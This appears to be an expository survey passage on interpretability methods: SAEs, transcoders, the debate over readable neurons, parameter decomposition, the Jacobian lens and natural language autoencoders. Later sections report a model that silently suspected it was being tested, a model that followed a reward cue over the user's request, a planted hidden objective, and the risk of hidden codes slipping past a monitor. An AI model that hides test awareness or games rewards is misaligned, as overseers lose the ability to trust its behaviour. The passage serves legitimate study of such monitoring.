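| Gemma 2 2B, 131,072 latents | SAE | 80.5% | 75.8% | 1.60% |
| | Skip transcoder | 84.6% | 79.6% | 0.53% |

The plain transcoder's latents were easier to describe than the SAE's, but the transcoder disturbed the model slightly more. The skip transcoder did better on both counts. However, part of its advantage comes from its shortcut, a matrix that does some of the layer's work without latents. Nobody has described what this matrix does, and the latents' good scores don't cover it. Feature absorption was about as common in the transcoders as in the SAEs. The SAEs were trained on MLP outputs, so the result does not show that transcoders beat SAEs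 trained on the residual stream.

A crosscoder shares one dictionary across several layers. Each latent has a single strength for a given token but a separate direction in every layer, so the reconstruction at layer l is D_l z + b_l. This suits features that a model spreads over several layers or carries from one to the next, which separate SAEs might list once per layer. McDougall and colleagues restricted their crosscoders so that each latent reads from one layer and can reconstruct only that layer and later ones. Information from a later layer therefore cannot help to explain an earlier one. A cross-layer transcoder applies the same idea to MLPs, with latents that help to predict the outputs of several MLPs.

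Crosscoders can also use one dictionary for two models that process the same text, such as a model before and after further training. If a latent has a sizeable direction in only one of the models, it may represent something the other lacks.

### From 512 latents to 34 million

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues applied SAEs to a transformer with a single layer and 512 MLP neurons. They trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion activations, and studied one with 4,096 latents in detail. One of the researchers scored samples for interpretability without knowing whether each came from a latent or a neuron. The median latent scored 12 and the median neuron scored 0, on a scale where anything above 8 counted as quite interpretable. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues, 2026) later found that latents also separate concepts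 better than neurons do.

Bricken and colleagues measured the reconstruction's fit by substituting it for the MLP's activations. This worsened the model's predictions 21% as much as setting the activations to zero did, so they reported that the latents recovered 79% of the MLP's contribution. The largest dictionary recovered 94.5%.

In May 2024, Templeton and colleagues tested whether the method would work on a commercial model. They trained three SAEs on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. On average, fewer than 300 were active on a given token. Some latents responded to the same concept in several languages and in images, though the researchers had trained the SAEs only on text. The best-known example is a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge. The researchers claimed that the method produced interpretable features in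 a large model, but not that it had found all of them. About 65% of the latents in the largest SAE were "dead", or never active in a sample of 10 million tokens, which left about 12 million in use.

A month later, Gao and colleagues reported an SAE with 16 million latents for GPT-4, trained on 40 billion tokens. Only 7% of its latents were dead, because they had changed how they initialized and trained it. When they looked at random examples, many latents, especially in GPT-4, still had no single clear meaning.

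Their results look very different depending on the measure. The GPT-4 SAE scored 98.2% on the measure that gave Bricken and colleagues 79%. But that measure compares the reconstruction with setting the whole residual stream to zero, which wrecks a model, so even a poor reconstruction scores well. Gao and colleagues preferred to compare training computation. With the reconstruction in place, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model that would take 10% of GPT-4's computation to train.

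Outside researchers could not use the Claude dictionaries because the model is private. Gemma Scope 2, which Google DeepMind (2025) released in December, is among the largest open collections in 2026. It covers the whole Gemma 3 family, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. It has SAEs for the attention output, MLP output and residual stream of every layer, mostly with about 16,000 or 256,000 latents. Four layers of each model also have residual-stream SAEs with up to about a million latents. The collection also includes skip transcoders for every layer, crosscoders that span four layers and, for the two smallest models, cross-layer transcoders.

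McDougall and colleagues, who built the collection, write that researchers still don't agree on how to measure an SAE's quality. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* adds that the team has made fundamental research on tools like SAEs a lower priority.

### What the dictionary leaves out

An activation is the sum of its reconstruction and an error, x = x̂ + e. Researchers report the error's size as explained variance, which is 1 minus the average squared error divided by the average squared distance of the activations from their mean. It was at least 65% for the Claude SAEs, so up to 35% of the variation may have been left unexplained.

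Engels, Riggs and Tegmark (2024) found in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* that a linear function of the activation can predict a large part of the error, so the remainder is not just random noise. Some of the predictable error might simply come from shrinkage. In the toy example, the error for (1, 0) was (0.1, 0), a tenth of the activation. But they also found that the size of a small SAE's error on a token predicts the size of a large SAE's error on the same token, so the same tokens stay difficult as the dictionary grows. They divided the unexplained variance in SAEs for a Gemma model into features missing from the dictionary, error that is linear in the activation, and the remaining non-linear error.

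A larger dictionary may never remove all of an SAE's reconstruction error. Gao and colleagues fitted a curve to the errors of SAEs trained on GPT-4 activations, and it fit much better when they included some error that adding latents cannot remove. If we extend their curve to an unlimited dictionary, about 20% of the variance remains unexplained with 32 active latents per token, and about 18% with 128. Gao and colleagues suggest that the activations may also contain noise or other kinds of structure.

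The size of the error also doesn't show how much it affects the model's output. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, trained SAEs on GPT-2 Small to preserve the model's final predictions instead of its activations. To keep the rise in prediction loss to about 0.145, an ordinary SAE needed an average of 69 active latents per token, while the new kind needed 28. This suggests that ordinary SAEs use many latents for details that hardly affect the output. But the new SAEs made the later layers' activations quite different from the original ones, so the model may have computed its predictions in a different way. When the researchers also penalised differences in later layers, the SAE still needed only 37 active latents.

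Templeton and colleagues tested completeness more directly by checking their dictionaries for concepts that the model clearly knew. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but they found latents for only about 60% of them in the largest dictionary. Common concepts were much more likely to have a latent than rare ones. They estimated that finding a latent for a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would take a dictionary with about a billion live latents. Like Olah, they thought most features were probably still missing, and expected that finding them all with current methods would take much more computation than training the model had.

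A developer might check a model for deception by listing its active latents and find none related to it. The dictionary may lack such a latent, and the evidence could instead be in the reconstruction error or spread over latents with other names. Templeton and colleagues note that "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together specify New York City, even if the dictionary had no latent for the city itself.

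## Are single neurons already readable?

An SAE only approximates the activations it reconstructs, which leaves an error term. A model's own neurons leave no error term, because their outputs, multiplied by the weights that follow them, add up to exactly what the MLP writes to the residual stream. Researchers can also read neurons without training a second network. If neurons had clear meanings, they would be the obvious place to look for an MLP's features. Most researchers decided years ago that neurons don't have clear meanings, but in October 2026 someone who had helped persuade them argued that they had all misread the evidence.

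### Why researchers gave up on neurons

The most famous polysemantic neuron, from the early image-recognition network InceptionV1, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Neurons in language models seemed no easier to interpret. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) recounts that a project Cammarata started at OpenAI found in 2023 that only about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable, even by its most generous measure. That same year, Bricken and colleagues gave the median neuron in their one-layer model a score of 0, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it.

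*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) lists two other reasons why researchers moved away from neurons. Models seemed to represent the same concept differently from layer to layer, which would make it hard to relate neurons in different layers. Facts also seemed to be spread over many neurons, so reading or editing any one of them would achieve little.

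If superposition causes polysemantic neurons, unrelated features share a neuron only because they rarely interfere with each other. Many other groupings would have worked almost as well, so knowing which features share a neuron reveals very little. Researchers would first have to separate the features, which SAEs are designed to do.

### Gated neurons

A ReLU neuron takes one weighted sum of its inputs. Many current language models instead use a gated neuron, known as SwiGLU, which takes two weighted sums and multiplies them:

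h = SiLU(g·x) × (u·x)

SiLU(z) = z × sigmoid(z)

Here x is the input to the MLP, and g and u are two lists of weights. SiLU, a smooth version of ReLU, leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero, so the first sum acts as a gate that lets the second through or blocks it. The neuron then adds h times a fixed vector, w, to the residual stream.

| Gate, g·x | Second sum, u·x | SiLU(g·x) | Output, h |
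|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2.86 | 5.72 |
| 3 | −2 | 2.86 | −5.72 |
| −3 | 2 | −0.14 | −0.28 |
| −3 | −2 | −0.14 | 0.28 |

A ReLU neuron can only add its vector to the residual stream. When its gate is open, a SwiGLU neuron can add or subtract its vector w, depending on the sign of the second sum. Because the two signs have opposite effects and may occur in quite different texts, Cammarata treats each as a separate unit, called a pole.

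Researchers who ignore the signs can miss a neuron's effect, as one of Shone and Dunlap's examples, a neuron in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B, shows. Its gate is open only when the neuron's output is negative, so in practice the neuron adds −w, which pushes the model towards the word "John". An automated description of when the neuron activates, the kind that much past work relied on, does not mention John.

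However, counting a neuron's positive and negative poles separately makes neurons look less polysemantic. Suppose a neuron's positive outputs all concern boats and its negative outputs all concern tax. An older study would have counted it as one polysemantic neuron, but it now counts as two poles with one topic each.

### Neurons that grow

The difficulty of reading single neurons first appeared in image models, where one neuron responded to both cats and cars. Cammarata, who works at the AI company Goodfire, now thinks that this neuron responded to a V shape that cat faces and car fronts have in common, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an article in MIT Technology Review.

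Researchers could easily interpret almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer. Cammarata retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, but with architectural improvements that others had since developed to help deep layers learn. In the new version, 99–100% of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smallest networks covered broader categories. For example, a small network might have one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger one had separate neurons for specific cars. If superposition had made the original neurons hard to interpret, neurons in the smallest networks should instead have combined the most unrelated things.

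Language models have neurons that respond to odd assortments of text. Cammarata attributes most of these to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron comes to detect more kinds of text as training continues. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", later also "diy", and later still "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". To a researcher who saw only the finished neuron, "iy" and "do it yourself" would seem unrelated, because the link between them comes from how the neuron developed during training.

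The growth explanation predicts that each new trigger will be close in meaning or form to one the neuron already had, while the superposition explanation, in which features share neurons merely because they do not interfere, allows the new trigger to be anything. Researchers can test this by examining checkpoints saved during training, and Cammarata reports that growth holds in every case examined so far. But the test needs a strict definition of "close", because almost any two things can be connected through enough small steps, and a lenient judge would find a plausible link between an arbitrary pair.

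Cammarata estimates that in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, about 90% of poles have one main function, often with minor related ones. About 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% remain unexplained. Cammarata reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters, but describes the audits as preliminary and the essay as a working hypothesis.

### What the measurements found

Cammarata's colleagues at Goodfire published more systematic results in November. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026) studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each MLP layer in such a model contains many small MLPs, called experts, and a router selects a few of them for each token. This model also has a shared expert that processes every token.

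They first tested how many neurons matter at once. For every token, they kept the strongest 7.8% of activations in the selected experts (320 of 4,096 in each layer) and set the rest to zero, which raised the model's prediction loss by 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence on later layers came from its extreme outputs, above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. This would make a neuron much easier to describe, because a description would only need to cover a small fraction of its activity.

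Tigges and colleagues counted a neuron's functions by tracing which earlier neurons drove it and which later ones used its output, then grouping similar patterns into "modes", instead of relying only on whether the texts that activate it look alike. Most neurons had either a single mode or one dominant mode. A neuron for Colorado, for instance, had a rare second mode for tornadoes. They accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

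AI agents then experimented on the neurons and wrote a description of each. The researchers tested the descriptions in three ways.

- **Detection.** A judge model used the description to predict whether a neuron would fire in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- **Simulation.** A model used the description to estimate the neuron's output token by token where it was strongly active. Removing a neuron damages the model's predictions, and substituting the estimates for the missing outputs undid 73% of the damage that could be undone. If removal raised the loss by 10 units and a perfect simulation could restore 8, for example, the estimates would restore about 5.8.
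- **Writing new text.** A model used the description to write passages that made the neuron fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The simulation result is the most informative of these, because a vague description would not predict the right strength on the right token.

Arora and colleagues tested neurons as parts of circuits. One of their tasks was to choose the right verb after a phrase such as "The secretaries near the cars", which should continue with "have" and not "has". They scored each neuron in Llama 3.1 8B by how much it contributed to the preference for the right verb. They kept only the highest-scoring neurons, set all the others to their average activations, and calculated

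faithfulness = (P_circuit − P_none) / (P_model − P_none)

The score compares the model's preference for the right verb with only the circuit intact, with every neuron set to its average, and in the full model. A score of 1 means that the circuit alone accounts for the model's preference. A second test disabled only the circuit to check whether the preference disappeared. A circuit of about 200 neurons came close to a perfect result on both tests.

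This was roughly the number of SAE latents needed for the same task. Neurons had done worse in earlier comparisons, partly because those comparisons used the MLP's output, where a matrix has already mixed the neurons together. Circuits built from the numbers in that output had to be about 100 times larger. Arora and colleagues also used a better method to score each neuron's contribution. With the older method, neurons had still needed somewhat larger circuits than latents did.

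In a second task, the model had to go from a city to its state and then to the state's capital. Small groups of neurons encoded the intermediate steps, and changing their activations changed the answer. A small circuit is easier to study, but its neurons can still have other functions. The same neuron might help the model produce "have" in one sentence and do something unrelated in the next.

Shone and Dunlap avoided part of this problem by looking at what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what makes it fire. They translated each neuron's output vector into words with a tool called the Jacobian lens. The neuron for "John" is active in a prompt about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and in one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The prompts are almost unrelated, but the neuron contributes the same thing in both. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once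 in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled.

They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. Facts were spread over many neurons, and they usually had to change many of these neurons to make the model get a fact wrong. But those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so a researcher could still make sense of them.

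The 1% figure concerns what neurons contribute, but some uses depend on what activates them. For example, an auditor who sees the "John" neuron fire cannot tell whether the user is asking about password cracking or the Bible. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap found that selected neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples. The neurons' output vectors worked about as well for steering as trained steering directions.

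### What critics dispute

Cammarata's essay drew excitement and scepticism. Chris Potts of Stanford University told MIT Technology Review that it was little more than a hunch and didn't make the underlying problems any easier, as *Media Monitor* reports. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but not a significant update to the big picture. Both commented before Tigges and colleagues published their measurements, which address Potts's complaint better than Nanda's. Cammarata conceded in the same article that some readers had taken the claims too far, and that it was still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

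Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center objected that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models. His figure is compatible with the 90% figure because the two measure different things. Researchers could know the main function of nearly every neuron and still not know how neurons together produce a proof or a refusal.

*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) identifies one obstacle to that further step. Suppose one unit writes to the residual stream along f₁ and a later unit reads along f₂, two of the directions from the three-feature example in the plane. The connection between the units has a strength of f₁·f₂ = −½, even if they are unrelated. A researcher who reads the weights would see a sizeable link that serves no purpose in the model. Turner and colleagues call such links interference weights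 and argue that they could remain even if researchers had a perfect set of features. They also hold the traditional view that neurons are polysemantic. Their work and Shone and Dunlap's both came from Anthropic, so the company's researchers do not all agree on this point.

The most direct challenge to the Goodfire measurements is *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, by a group that posts as inneratom-ai (2026). The group measured how many neurons each of 23 models had to keep to stay within the 2.9% rise in loss. In four families of models without separate experts, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so it needed more neurons for each token.

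| Model family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

Each of the 286,000 neurons could still be readable on its own. The loss limit may also be slightly stricter for large models, because 2.9% of their lower loss is a smaller amount. Even so, no person could go through 286,000 neurons to explain a single token, so automated tools would have to do it.

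The group also questioned the figure for Goodfire's own model, because Tigges and colleagues had left the shared expert untouched. Once inneratom-ai counted that expert's neurons too, the share that the model kept under Goodfire's rule rose from 7.8% to about 18%. When the group ranked all the active neurons together, the model needed 12% of them to stay within the budget. Both shares are still small.

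Neurons inside an expert look unusually selective, in that their strongest activations fall on only a few distinct tokens. But each expert receives only the tokens that the router sends it. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai also sorted the same tokens with a standard clustering algorithm instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective, so much of the apparent selectivity in those models came from the sorting. They have not run this check on the model that Goodfire tested, where the choice of expert depends much less on which token it is. A router also cannot explain Cammarata's estimate of 90%, since Qwen3-32B has no router.

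That estimate also depends on what counts as one job. Cammarata mentions a neuron for the Titanic whose weaker activations include other voyages and steam engines, which could be counted as one job or three. A researcher who ignores weak activations will count fewer jobs, as will one who treats similar idioms in two languages as the same thing. The count can also be too high. Some of the Titanic neuron's seemingly unrelated activations came just before the word "boat", but the analysis tool didn't show this because it used only earlier text.

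Cammarata responds that the exact number matters much less than why things share a neuron. That is reasonable as a research strategy, but it means the change from 1.7% in 2023 to 90% in 2026 doesn't count as a measured improvement. The models, tools and criteria all changed in between. The group at inneratom-ai plans a labelling study to test the 90% claim.

Tigges and colleagues rely less on such judgements, because they test whether a description predicts the neuron's activity. But comparing against random text makes the test easy. Most random passages have nothing to do with any American state, so "names of American states" would probably pass as a description of the Colorado neuron. It would fail if the comparison included passages about Utah.

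Even 95% accuracy can be poor for a neuron that rarely fires. Suppose a neuron fires in one passage in 1,000, and the judge is right about 95% of the passages that activate it and 95% of those that do not. In 100,000 passages, the judge would pick out 95 of the 100 that activate the neuron, but also 4,995 that do not. The simulation test is more demanding, but it covers only the parts of text where the neuron is strongly active.

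The choice of prompts matters too. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, the blogger testingthewaters (2026) praises the Goodfire work but points out that one purpose of this research was to anticipate unseen problems in situations unlike the training data. A small average rise in loss is little evidence about those cases. A model might need its weak activations only for some rare behaviour, and removing them would then barely change the average.

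### Compression in the stream but not in the neurons

Superposition could occur in a model without affecting its neurons. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) argues that typical transformers store extra features in nearly perpendicular directions in the residual stream, but not in the MLP neurons. The claim is about well-trained models near full capacity, since a model with spare capacity would not need to compress anything.

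The residual stream has more need for compression than neurons do, because every layer writes to it, while a neuron has to serve only its own layer. By inneratom-ai's figures, the largest Gemma 3 model has about 1.3 million neurons. They all write to a stream of only a few thousand numbers, so their output vectors cannot all be perpendicular.

Linsefors also argues that superposition everywhere would create too much noise. A neuron that reads from a compressed stream already picks up some interference. If it also served several unrelated functions, it would write an ambiguous signal back to the stream, and later layers would have to handle both problems. A model could perhaps correct these errors along the way, but Linsefors thinks the correction would probably use more resources than it saved.

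A small artificial network once looked like a counterexample. It seemed to compute 100 ReLU functions with only 50 neurons, and its loss was lower than if it had computed 50 of them and ignored the rest. But in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2025) found that the network was mixing its inputs through a noisy residual stream. They doubt that it was computing more functions than it had neurons. This removes one piece of evidence against Linsefors, but it doesn't establish what happens in a large language model.

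If Linsefors is right, researchers could study an MLP through its neurons but would still need something like an SAE for the residual stream. Linsefors's last argument draws on a method that uses neither neurons nor SAEs.

### Splitting up the weights

SAEs and neurons both describe a model through its activations. Parameter decomposition splits up the weights instead, on the view that activations show the results of a computation while the weights determine how the model performs it. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) sets out three requirements for the pieces, or components:

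1. They add up to the model's original weights.
2. The model needs as few of them as possible to reproduce its behaviour on any given input.
3. Each one is as simple as possible.

A layer with two inputs and two neurons is enough to show how this differs from studying neurons. Suppose the first neuron computes 2x₁ + x₂ and the second computes x₁ + 2x₂. We can write their weights as a matrix and split it in two:

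| | Weights of neuron 1 | Weights of neuron 2 | Output for input (1, 1) | Output for input (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole layer | 2, 1 | 1, 2 | (3, 3) | (1, −1) |
| Component A | 1.5, 1.5 | 1.5, 1.5 | (3, 3) | (0, 0) |
| Component B | 0.5, −0.5 | −0.5, 0.5 | (0, 0) | (1, −1) |

Both neurons are active on both inputs, so neither neuron corresponds to one input. Component A alone produces the output for (1, 1), and component B alone does so for (1, −1). If the layer received only multiples of these two inputs, A and B would be better units than the neurons, since each input needs just one of them. Each component also extends across both neurons, so a study of single neurons could easily miss it.

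Researchers who use this method define a feature by the mechanism that handles it. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* suggests that this could help with the dispute over what "feature" means, and with the tendency of SAEs to split one feature into several as the dictionary grows.

Goodfire has since applied a newer version, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), to a small language model. VPD looks for simple components, only a small fraction of which account for the model's behaviour on any one input. Training removes components that the model supposedly does not need and checks that the output stays the same. It chooses some removals to do as much damage as possible, because a component can look unnecessary when removed in one combination but matter in another. The method also works on attention layers, which have been hard to explain with SAEs and transcoders.

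Linsefors notes that VPD found fewer active components in the MLPs than there are neurons. If the MLPs implemented many more mechanisms than they have neurons, one would expect the opposite. However, the count comes from a small model, and a method that rewards using few components could merge two rare mechanisms or miss both.

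## Can internal states be translated into words?

Someone has to describe a latent or neuron before anyone can read it. In 2026, Anthropic published two methods that turn an activation into words without this step. The Jacobian lens, which Shone and Dunlap used to read neurons' output vectors, produces a ranked list of words, while a natural language autoencoder produces a few paragraphs of prose.

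### The Jacobian lens

Activations in the last layer are easy to read because the model itself multiplies them by a fixed matrix, U, to score every token in its vocabulary. The tokens with the highest scores are the most likely to come next. An older method, the logit lens, also applies U to activations in middle layers. This assumes that a direction means the same thing in every layer, and the results from earlier layers are often unreadable.

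The Jacobian lens corrects for changes between layers. If we nudge an activation x in a middle layer, the final activation changes by roughly J times the nudge, where J is a matrix of derivatives called the Jacobian. For *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Anthropic's researchers averaged J over 1,000 prompts, counting effects on the same token and on all later ones. They then calculated

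scores = U × norm(Jx)

where norm is the rescaling that the model normally applies before U.

The averaging separates what an activation represents from how the model uses it in one prompt. Suppose a direction represents France, and we measure how much a nudge along it raises the scores of four words.

| The prompt asks for | "France" | "Paris" | "euro" | "French" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The capital | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
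| The currency | 0.4 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| The language | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The answer ranks first in each prompt, but "France" has the highest average across the three because the model might go on to mention France in any of them.

When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, it only counted. Meanwhile, the lens listed "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the reply. However, the lens's output is mostly noise in the first third of the model, and in the last few layers it shows only the predicted next token. In its basic form, the lens also covers only concepts that have a single token of their own.

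The lens also doesn't determine which features are present. A vocabulary has more tokens than an activation has dimensions, so the same activation can be written as a sum of word directions in many ways. The researchers prefer sums with few words, the same preference that favoured the spurious "French question" feature in the plane. They call the set of all such sums the J-space, and acknowledge that their limit on the number of words is somewhat arbitrary. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, written at Anthropic's request, treats the J-space as only an approximation to the space in which the model does its thinking.

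Kola Ayonrinde led a project to reduce the noise, and Anthropic published the result, the J++ lens, in October 2026. The original lens gives every position in the text equal weight, even where the derivatives are very noisy. The J++ lens sorts each layer's activations into clusters, fits a Jacobian to each cluster and combines the Jacobians using learned weights. In practice, the weights mostly discard bad clusters.

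Suppose a nudge raises the score of "France" by 0.4 at 90 of 100 positions but lowers it by 5 at the other ten. The plain average is 0.9 × 0.4 − 0.1 × 5 = −0.14, so "France" would move down the list. Discarding the ten noisy positions raises the average to 0.4.

The J++ lens also computes the derivatives differently, using a method from another variant, the R-lens, and filters out spurious words. In Anthropic's tests, it showed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than either earlier lens. The finished lens still has one matrix per layer, so it treats every activation in a layer the same way, regardless of cluster.

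### Natural language autoencoders

A list of words can include "rabbit" without making clear that the model is planning to end a line of verse with it. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, used two copies of the model under study to try to produce full descriptions.

1. The verbalizer receives a prompt that asks for a description of an activation, with the activation x itself inserted in place of one token. It writes a text of up to about 500 tokens.
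2. The reconstructor, a copy that stops at the layer x came from, reads only this text. A learned linear map, plus a constant, turns its last activation into an estimate, x̂.

The loss is the average of ‖x − x̂‖², the same reconstruction error as in an SAE, but here the information has to pass through a text instead of a few active latents.

An untrained verbalizer writes nonsense because it has never received a middle-layer activation as input, so the researchers began with supervised training. Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and guessed what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each one. The verbalizer learned to produce these guesses from the activations, and the reconstructor learned to reconstruct the activations from the guesses. After this training, the reconstructions typically explained 30–40% of the variance in the activations.

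The verbalizer then wrote descriptions of new activations, and reinforcement learning made the descriptions that led to smaller reconstruction errors more likely. The reconstructor trained on the same descriptions at the same time. Explained variance rose to 0.6–0.8.

This loss does not require a description to be true. If a verbalizer wrote "dogs" for every activation about cats and "cats" for every activation about dogs, and the reconstructor learned the same swap, the pair could rebuild the activations perfectly. Only the first stage of training and a penalty on changes to the verbalizer's writing keep the descriptions in readable English. In some early runs without the first stage, the text became garbled while the reconstruction improved.

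### Checking the descriptions

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained autoencoders on activations from Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6, each taken from a layer two-thirds of the way through the model. They ran five tests in which they knew what information the activation should contain, such as a user's occupation that the model could infer from the conversation. Scores rose during training for all three models, though sometimes only slightly, as when the Opus 4.6 score on one classification test went from 83% to 86%. The Opus autoencoder had the lowest explained variance but the best scores on four of the five tests. A language model that read the original prompt would probably do well on all five, so the tests are better for comparing autoencoders than for showing that autoencoders are needed.

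The researchers also checked particular descriptions by other means. In one case, Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". At the end of that line, before the model had written the next one, the description already mentioned "rabbit". The researchers edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They then ran both versions through the reconstructor and subtracted one result from the other:

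steering direction = x̂(edited) − x̂(original)

Adding this direction to the model's activation changed the rhyme to "mouse" or "house" about half the time. But this could have happened simply because the edit put "mouse" into the text.

Another experiment avoids that problem. A user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt indicated that the model would be rewarded for even ones, and Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, left "odd" and "even" unchanged, and steered the model with the difference between the two versions. It then gave odd numbers much more often, and more often than when steered with a random direction. This is better evidence that the description captured something the model was using. But the original behaviour was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

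The most useful check came from an unexplained fault in early versions of Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In the Russian case, the descriptions mentioned Russian well before the reply began, and even before the most obvious cue in the prompt, the word "vodka". The researchers suspected the cause was training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the answer. They searched the training data and found such examples.

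They also used the descriptions to look for signs that Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested. They sampled 50 tokens from each transcript and flagged the transcript if any of the 50 descriptions referred to a test. They flagged 4% of ordinary coding transcripts, and more than 5% of transcripts in 10 of 16 evaluations. In seven of those ten, the model never mentioned a test in its own writing. Because nobody can directly observe what the model believed, they checked how the share of flagged transcripts changed under different conditions. The share rose when they steered the model towards awareness of testing and fell when they steered it away. It also tended to fall when prompts were more realistic. The share is therefore useful for comparisons, but flagging 20% of transcripts does not mean that the model is 20% sure it is in a test.

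These autoencoders also helped AI agents discover an objective that researchers had planted in a model.

### Invented details

The descriptions often contain false statements about the text the model was reading. Given a passage on Korean historical records, the Opus 4.6 verbalizer named a source, *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, that the passage did not mention. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports that, for Opus 4.6, 64% of claims about a text's theme were right, compared with 28% of claims about particular people or things and 24% of claims about details. Any particular detail is therefore probably false unless something else supports it.

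Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims were more likely to be true if they also appeared in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. Deleting a true claim also increased the reconstruction error more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to use for checking individual claims. The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training.

*How robust are natural language autoencoders* tests the cats-and-dogs problem. The researchers trained two autoencoders on the small model Qwen2.5-7B. One started from Claude's best guesses about each text, as usual, and the other from statements Claude had deliberately made false. Another Claude model then judged how many of each verbalizer's claims fitted the text.

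| Starting statements | Explained variance before and after reinforcement learning | Claims that fitted the text, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Best guesses | 0.61 → 0.70 | 21% → 7.6% |
| Deliberate falsehoods | 0.33 → 0.68 | 0.08% → 0.7% |

The second autoencoder reconstructed activations almost as well as the first, even though more than 99% of the claims in its descriptions were wrong. Reinforcement learning improved the first autoencoder's reconstructions but made its descriptions less accurate. Explained variance therefore can't be used to judge whether a description is true.

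The false descriptions still carried information. Even when told to lie, Claude nearly always quoted the last word of the text correctly, and an autoencoder that started from only the final paragraph of each guess, the part about the last token, reached 0.67. The errors may also have followed a pattern that the reconstructor could decode. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling them and translating them into French, which hardly affected reconstruction. Those tests would catch a code in the wording, but they could miss a consistent swap of meanings, because paraphrasing and translation preserve meaning.

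Training does remove some kinds of invented text. In another experiment, *How robust are natural language autoencoders* added "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every starting guess, and the sentence disappeared within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. The sentence was the same for every activation, so it took up space without helping the reconstructor. A false detail that varies with the activation can help the reconstructor, so training does not discourage it.

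Qwen2.5-7B is small and the researchers used little data, so the exact rates may not apply to Claude. A more basic limitation is that all these rates cover only claims about the text, which anyone can check by reading it. Nobody has an error rate for claims about what the model is planning or suspects, which are the claims people most want from these descriptions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that the verbalizer, because it is a capable language model, could infer things that the activation does not encode. It could also leave things out, because it may be unable to put some of the information in an activation into words.

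A verbalizer can guess more easily when it is asked a specific question. The question "Does the model think the user is Russian?" suggests its own answer, so a "yes" is weaker evidence than an open-ended description that mentions Russian unprompted. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also trained verbalizers to answer questions about activations, and found that rewording a question could shift the scores by 10%.

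The method generates about 500 tokens of text to describe each activation, so applying it to every token in a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens is impractical.

### Why two teams changed their aims

Both methods describe one activation at a time and don't produce a list of a model's features. These descriptions may be enough for someone investigating a particular incident. Two of the largest interpretability teams have moved towards that kind of work and away from trying to explain a model completely, which could have started from a full list of its features.

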